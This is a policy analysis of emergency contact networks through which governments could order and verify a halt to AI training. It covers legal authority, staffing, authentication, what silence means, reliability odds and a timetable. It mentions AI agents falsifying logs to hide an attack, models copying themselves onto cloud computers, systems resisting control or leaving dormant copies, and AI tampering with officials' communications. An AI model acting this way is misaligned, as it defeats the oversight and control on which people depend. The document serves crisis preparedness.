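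In many countries, nobody may clearly hold the power to order a halt in AI training. None of the AI laws and arrangements in place at the end of 2026 covers one, and The Progressive's *An AI Threat Looms and We Are Not Prepared* (2026) criticized California's and New York's measures for dealing with continuing oversight and not with a crisis. A duty officer who reached a minister under these arrangements would probably find that the minister could only ask a company to stop, unless government lawyers could justify using a general emergency power. China may be better placed, since its government has wide powers over technology companies. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that President Xi Jinping called in April 2025 for systems of "early risk warning and emergency response" for AI.

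*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) suggests using a scenario to find such gaps. If an unreleased model copied itself onto rented cloud computers, who would detect it, which agency would be responsible, and what legal powers would that agency need to stop the model? In a pilot, the researchers judged that governments could rarely use the capabilities they needed in time unless they had prepared them beforehand. This is weak evidence, because the researchers did the ratings themselves and covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, rating each at most twice, but it is consistent with current law.

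Developers often rent their machines, so a contact point needs duty numbers for both developers and data-centre operators. The developer can save its work and stop a run in an orderly way, and the operator can cut the run off if the developer refuses or has lost control of its own systems.

States that receive a request must also recognise the reason for it. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear consensus on the best warning signs that people are losing control of an AI system. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) borrowed WHO's idea of always-notifiable diseases. Its framework sends three kinds of event straight to international coordination, before anyone has proved harm: an AI helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of a model's weights (the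 numbers that make up a trained model), and a developer's loss of control of an AI system.

The study tested its framework on ten incidents. Five qualified for international coordination, two for a lower "alert" level and three for no international response. The only loss-of-control case was one of the two alerts, so even a short list of triggers leaves officials with judgements to make. The study also notes that California's law counts the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if death, injury or property damage follows, so a company there may have no duty to report the event for which an early warning would be most useful. A halt network would do better with a low threshold for sending a warning and a much higher one for asking other states to stop training.

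### Who should host the office, and who should be awake

A government has three likely hosts for its contact point. Its national situation centre already has staff on duty all night, secure lines and a route to the head of government, but its staff may not understand a report about a training run. A cyber agency often has night staff too and knows the data-centre operators. In some countries, though, it belongs to an intelligence service (Britain's is part of GCHQ), and a foreign official may hesitate to describe a weakness in their country's systems to people whose colleagues hack foreign systems. An AI safety institute has staff who can weigh the evidence, but such institutes tend to be small and few have any power to give orders.

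The situation centre has the strongest case as the contact point, provided the institute's specialists are on call to support it. The IAEA divides the work in the same way, between a warning point and a competent authority. The cyber agency can keep the list of operators up to date, which it has its own reasons to do. Because this splits the work between offices, as Austria does for nuclear alerts, the centre's staff need a written rule to wake the specialist for every AI alert.

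Adding the contact point's work to an existing round-the-clock desk needs few extra staff, while a new desk needs about 5.3 posts to keep each position filled around the clock. Either way, the state also needs rotas for an AI specialist, a lawyer who knows the halt power and an interpreter. Contact points that kept only office hours would never both be open in the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. In winter, nine to five in Washington is ten at night to six in the morning in Beijing.

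### A named decision-maker and a short hold

The law should give the holder of a specific post, such as the minister responsible for technology, the power to order a halt, and should name at least two deputies in order. If the minister doesn't answer within 30 minutes, the duty officer rings the first deputy without asking anyone's permission. Naming the post keeps the arrangement valid after a reshuffle, and ranking the deputies beforehand prevents an argument at night about who is in charge.

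An official is more likely to use a power that is small and easy to reverse. The decision-maker might therefore have authority to order only a provisional 72-hour hold. Developers regularly save copies of an unfinished model, called checkpoints, so a stopped run can resume from the last one. The main cost is idle chips. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 Nvidia H100 chips at about $500,000, so a cluster of 100,000 would cost about $3.1 billion. Spread over a four-year life, that is $2.1 million a day, or $6.4 million for the hold. The cost falls if the operator gives the chips other work, such as running existing models.

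Governments may worry more about losing ground to a rival. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and a three-day halt is less than 2% of that lead. The United States could stop first and wait to see whether others followed, and China could do the same and fall only three days further behind. If asked to halt indefinitely, neither government could count on losing so little by stopping first.

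*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) supports a similar split between quick and lasting measures. For accidents, such as AI agents interacting too fast for people to supervise, it recommends automatic circuit-breakers that reset quickly, like stock exchange trading halts. For an AI system that actively resists control, it recommends escalating steps that senior officials authorise and keep in force until they have verified the result. A 72-hour hold is close to a circuit-breaker, and one minister can reasonably order it. A halt of several months would close projects worth billions, so the head of government or the cabinet should decide on it while the hold is in force.

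### Forged voices and compromised lines

Hotlines have always relied partly on people recognising each other. Lawfare recounts that during a war scare in 2020, General Mark Milley reportedly told his Chinese counterpart that he would call ahead if the United States were going to attack. That reassurance depended on his counterpart believing that the caller was Milley. Software can now imitate a voice from a recording, and someone could use a forged call to ask a government to shut down its most valuable industry.

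The simplest defence against a forged call is to hang up and ring back on the registered number, which defeats a forger who can imitate the voice but does not control the telephone line. In case the forger controls the line too, each side also asks for a code from a list that the embassies delivered by hand. A written version of the message should follow, digitally signed with a key that the office keeps on an offline device. Exercises need their own codes, because in 2008 Slovenia sent its neighbours a real alert on a form marked as an exercise.

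Contact points should verify an all-clear as carefully as a request to halt training. A forged request might idle some chips for three days, but a forged all-clear could restart a system that engineers had just contained.

The contact lines should not depend on the AI systems concerned. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, an essay by a specialist in humanitarian emergencies, raises the question of who keeps governments in contact if their normal lines have been compromised. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, VOA reported from a Reuters account. Similar agents inside a ministry's network might read or alter the emails in which officials discussed stopping them.

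At least one line should work without the public internet or a commercial cloud, for example a dedicated circuit or a satellite telephone. The office also has to check its own tools. Its switchboard may run in a data centre that the halt would affect. The translation software may come from the developer under suspicion, which is a good reason to keep a human interpreter on the rota.

Governments have built priority systems of this kind before. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes adapting CRITIC, an American system for urgent national security information that dates from 1959. The National Security Agency ran CRITIC, which sent each message to every recipient at once and overrode less urgent traffic. At the international level, the Institute for Security and Technology, which published Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), has a project,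 CATALINK, to build a resilient global communications system for preventing conflict.

### What silence means

If the minister and both deputies fail to answer within an hour, the rules can either make the duty officer wait, which amounts to refusing the halt, or let her order a 24-hour hold herself. Letting her order the hold gives a junior official power over a very large industry, and a saboteur could stop that industry by blocking three telephones and sending her one forged message. The state can reduce this risk by requiring matching alerts from two other governments, each checked separately, before she may act.

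Silence from another country is harder to interpret. If it counted as consent, somebody could commit a state to a halt by cutting its lines, and no government would accept that rule. If it counted as refusal, a broken cable could be mistaken for defiance. That mistake could be very dangerous under the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, which would let states answer a suspected violation with sabotage or, as a last resort, military force. The IAEA faced the same doubt about whether Iran's silence was deliberate in March 2026.

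A safer rule is to treat silence as "unconfirmed", since it proves neither that training has stopped nor that it continues. The callers then try the state's other lines, its embassy and finally a call between leaders, in that fixed order, while keeping their own holds in force. If the embassy has confirmed that the message reached the capital and no answer comes within 24 hours, the others may treat the silence as a refusal. By then a broken line is no longer a good explanation, and a government can only avoid the question knowingly.

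### Tests that include the person in charge

The network should make a surprise test call to each state once a month, and the caller should ask the duty officer to bring the decision-maker or a deputy to the telephone. Ministers will dislike this, but if each state lists three people, each person would take about four calls a year.

Once a year, the test should extend to a data centre and stop a real training run. At $2.1 million a day, pausing a cluster of 100,000 chips for an hour costs about $90,000, a small amount for the only proof that a halt order works. The test would also show developers whether they can restart a run within an hour.

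Publishing the results is awkward in a small network, because if one of five states misses a call, everyone will want to know which. The network could publish combined figures each year for how many calls succeeded, how long each step took and at what hours the calls came. Even if all sixty calls in a year succeeded, twelve to each state, each state's true miss rate could still be nearly 5%, and at that rate all five would answer about 78% of the time.

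### Reaching five states at once

Suppose five states host the relevant training runs, and all five have to answer. If each answers independently with the same probability, the chance that all answer is that probability raised to the fifth power. The 64% in the first row is the average share of participants that WHO reached by telephone in its Exercise Crystal drills.

| Lines in each state | Chance that one state answers | Chance that all five answer | All five, if a quarter of failures hit every line at once |
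|---|---|---|---|
| One line at 64% | 64% | 11% | 11% |
| Two lines at 64% | 87% | 50% | 39% |
| Three lines at 64% | 95% | 79% | 55% |
| One line at 99% | 99% | 95% | 95% |

The third column assumes that a second telephone fails independently of the first, which is rarely true. Both may ring at the same empty desk or use the same mobile network. One official may have entered both numbers incorrectly in the directory. Public holidays reduce the staff on every line, and an AI system that has broken into a ministry's network may disable both telephones at once.

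The last column accounts for this by assuming that a quarter of each line's failures affect every line in that state. The chance with three lines is then 55% instead of 79%, and adding more lines could never raise it above 62%. A state gains more from putting its second line in another building, on a separate network and answered by a different person, than from adding a third telephone to the same desk.

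Correlation between countries has a different effect. If the same conditions made all five states answer or fail together, all five would answer 64% of the time, compared with 11% if they answered independently, but nobody would answer the other 36% of the time.

Once a desk answers, it still has to reach its minister. If each desk answers 99% of the time but can reach its minister within an hour only 90% of the time, the chance of reaching all five ministers falls to 56%. With one equally reachable deputy in each state, the chance of reaching a minister or deputy in all five rises to 90%, and with two deputies it rises to 95%. If the five states then have to reach ten developers between them, with a 99% chance of reaching each, the chance of completing every contact drops to 86%.

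Each additional state that has to confirm also lowers the odds that all of them will answer. Finke imagines an agreement with 33 parties, NATO's members and China. If each answered 99% of the time, all 33 would answer 72% of the time. The network should therefore warn many states but wait for confirmation only from the few with a large training run on their territory.

### From first alert to confirmed halt

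This sample timetable follows an alert sent at 02:00 UTC on a Sunday in January, which is 10:00 on Sunday in Beijing and 21:00 on Saturday in Washington. Five states form only ten pairs, so they can call each other directly. They take monthly turns keeping the record.

| Time since alert | What happens | If it does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | State A holds its own comparable runs and sends a numbered alert to the other four on every line | |
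| 0:15 | A duty officer in each state acknowledges | State A tries the embassy |
| 0:30 | Each officer rings back, checks the code and wakes the specialist | The officer treats the alert as unverified and tells the others |
| 1:00 | Each state's decision-maker joins a call and hears the evidence | A deputy takes over |
| 1:30 | Each decision-maker orders a 72-hour hold or refuses, with reasons | The others record the state as unconfirmed |
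| 2:00 | Each state has reached its developers and data-centre operators | Police go to the site |
| 2:30 | Developers save their work and stop the runs | The operator cuts the run off |
| 3:00 | Each state reports which runs have stopped, and where | The others ask again through a second line |
| 24:00 | Visiting experts check the sites | The others record the halt as claimed but unchecked |
| 72:00 | The hold ends unless the governments renew it | |

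The limits for acknowledging and authenticating are copied from the IAEA's manual, and they would be hard to meet. If five states replied as promptly as the cybercrime contacts did in February 2024, when 35% replied within 15 minutes, all five would meet the first deadline about once in 200 attempts. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues allows 36 hours to acknowledge a concern. Under this timetable, every run would have been stopped for more than a day by then.

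The three-hour version is for a model that is already copying itself, or for stolen weights that someone is about to use. If a laboratory's tests instead suggest that a run due to finish in two months will produce a dangerous model, governments can spread the same steps over several days and make fewer mistakes.

Confirmation is the weakest part of the timetable. At three hours, the states have only each other's assurances, which rely on what the companies have told them. Electricity use would normally show whether a cluster had stopped, and an official can read a meter at the site without trusting logs that an AI system could have falsified. But if operators give the chips other work to save money, electricity use will barely fall. Governments have to choose between a cheap hold and one that others can easily check. For the first 24 hours, until the experts arrive, it seems better to leave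 the chips idle.

The halt's automatic expiry after 72 hours could release the system that caused the alarm. Gruetzemacher warns against relaxing containment before engineers have dealt with the threat, because a contained system may have left dormant copies that return when the restrictions lift. The 72-hour limit should therefore apply only to runs with no connection to the incident, and the system concerned should stay off until its home state has reported what it found.

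Longer halts need conditions for ending, which governments have rarely agreed in advance. Finke looked at arms-control and environmental treaties, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. For AI, Finke recommends a fixed period and a new organisation to work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. One drawback of a fixed period is that developers can use the wait to prepare larger training runs. To stop anyone gaining from an early start, the contact points should send a restart notice at least a day ahead, setting a single restart time for everyone and using the same authentication as the original request. That way, no government would learn from satellite images that a rival had resumed.

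### When governments do not want to stop

In Wuhan, in Tanzania and after the ruthenium leak, international bodies could reach the relevant office, but governments withheld what they knew or denied what had happened. A government would lose more by halting AI training than by admitting to an outbreak, so it is likely to be even more reluctant to disclose information. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by VOA, thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the limit of what US-China relations would allow. If he is right, better contact points would make governments easier to reach but would not make them more willing to cooperate.

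Better contact points can make a halt more likely only if governments are willing to stop. Suppose there is a 20% chance that all five governments would agree to stop if someone asked them in time. A network that reaches all five 11% of the time then produces a halt in about 2% of cases, and one that reaches them 90% of the time produces a halt in 18%. No network can raise the figure above 20%, and if no government is willing, it is zero. Mengesha and colleagues' pilot is consistent with this. Mobilising institutions was useful in most of their scenarios but counted as decisive in 4%, while containing an AI system already in use counted as decisive in 32%.

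However, a contact network can affect what an undecided government does. A minister who receives, within an hour, a checked alert, a specialist's opinion and the option of a three-day hold has an easier choice than one who hears rumours and a demand for an open-ended halt. She also knows that the other governments have received the same message and that one of them has already stopped training.

Preparing to join the network may matter more than the calls made through it. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that states should prepare now because a crisis may open the way to agreements that are impossible today. According to the paper, crises speed up the use of existing legal powers and emergency procedures but rarely create them, and the response stalls where people dispute who has authority. A state that joined the network would have to pass the law, name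 the minister and list the data centres beforehand. The network still could not find a secret training run or make a hostile government obey.

A contact point also creates dangers, beginning with false alarms. If a real emergency came once in ten years and a mistaken or forged request twice a year, only one request in 21 would be genuine. Idling five large clusters for each of the twenty false requests would cost about $640 million over the decade, roughly a fifth of the price of one cluster. The loss of trust would be worse, since after five false alarms an official would probably ignore the next request. The specialist's check in the first hour should stop most false requests, and a government that isn't sure can send the lower-level "alert" instead.

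A government might also request a halt to slow a competitor. Requiring the requesting government to stop its own comparable runs first, as State A does in the timetable, removes most of the advantage. A government could also use the network to spy, so the reporting form should cover only which runs have stopped, where and when. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that how long an incident channel lasts would depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

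A minister could also misuse the halt power at home, against a company that had annoyed the government. A court or parliamentary committee should review every hold within a month, including those that turned out to be justified. Scher and colleagues limit inspections to 20 a year in each country, and a halt network could set a much lower limit on requests, such as two a year from each state. A state that had used both would have to persuade another government to send a third.
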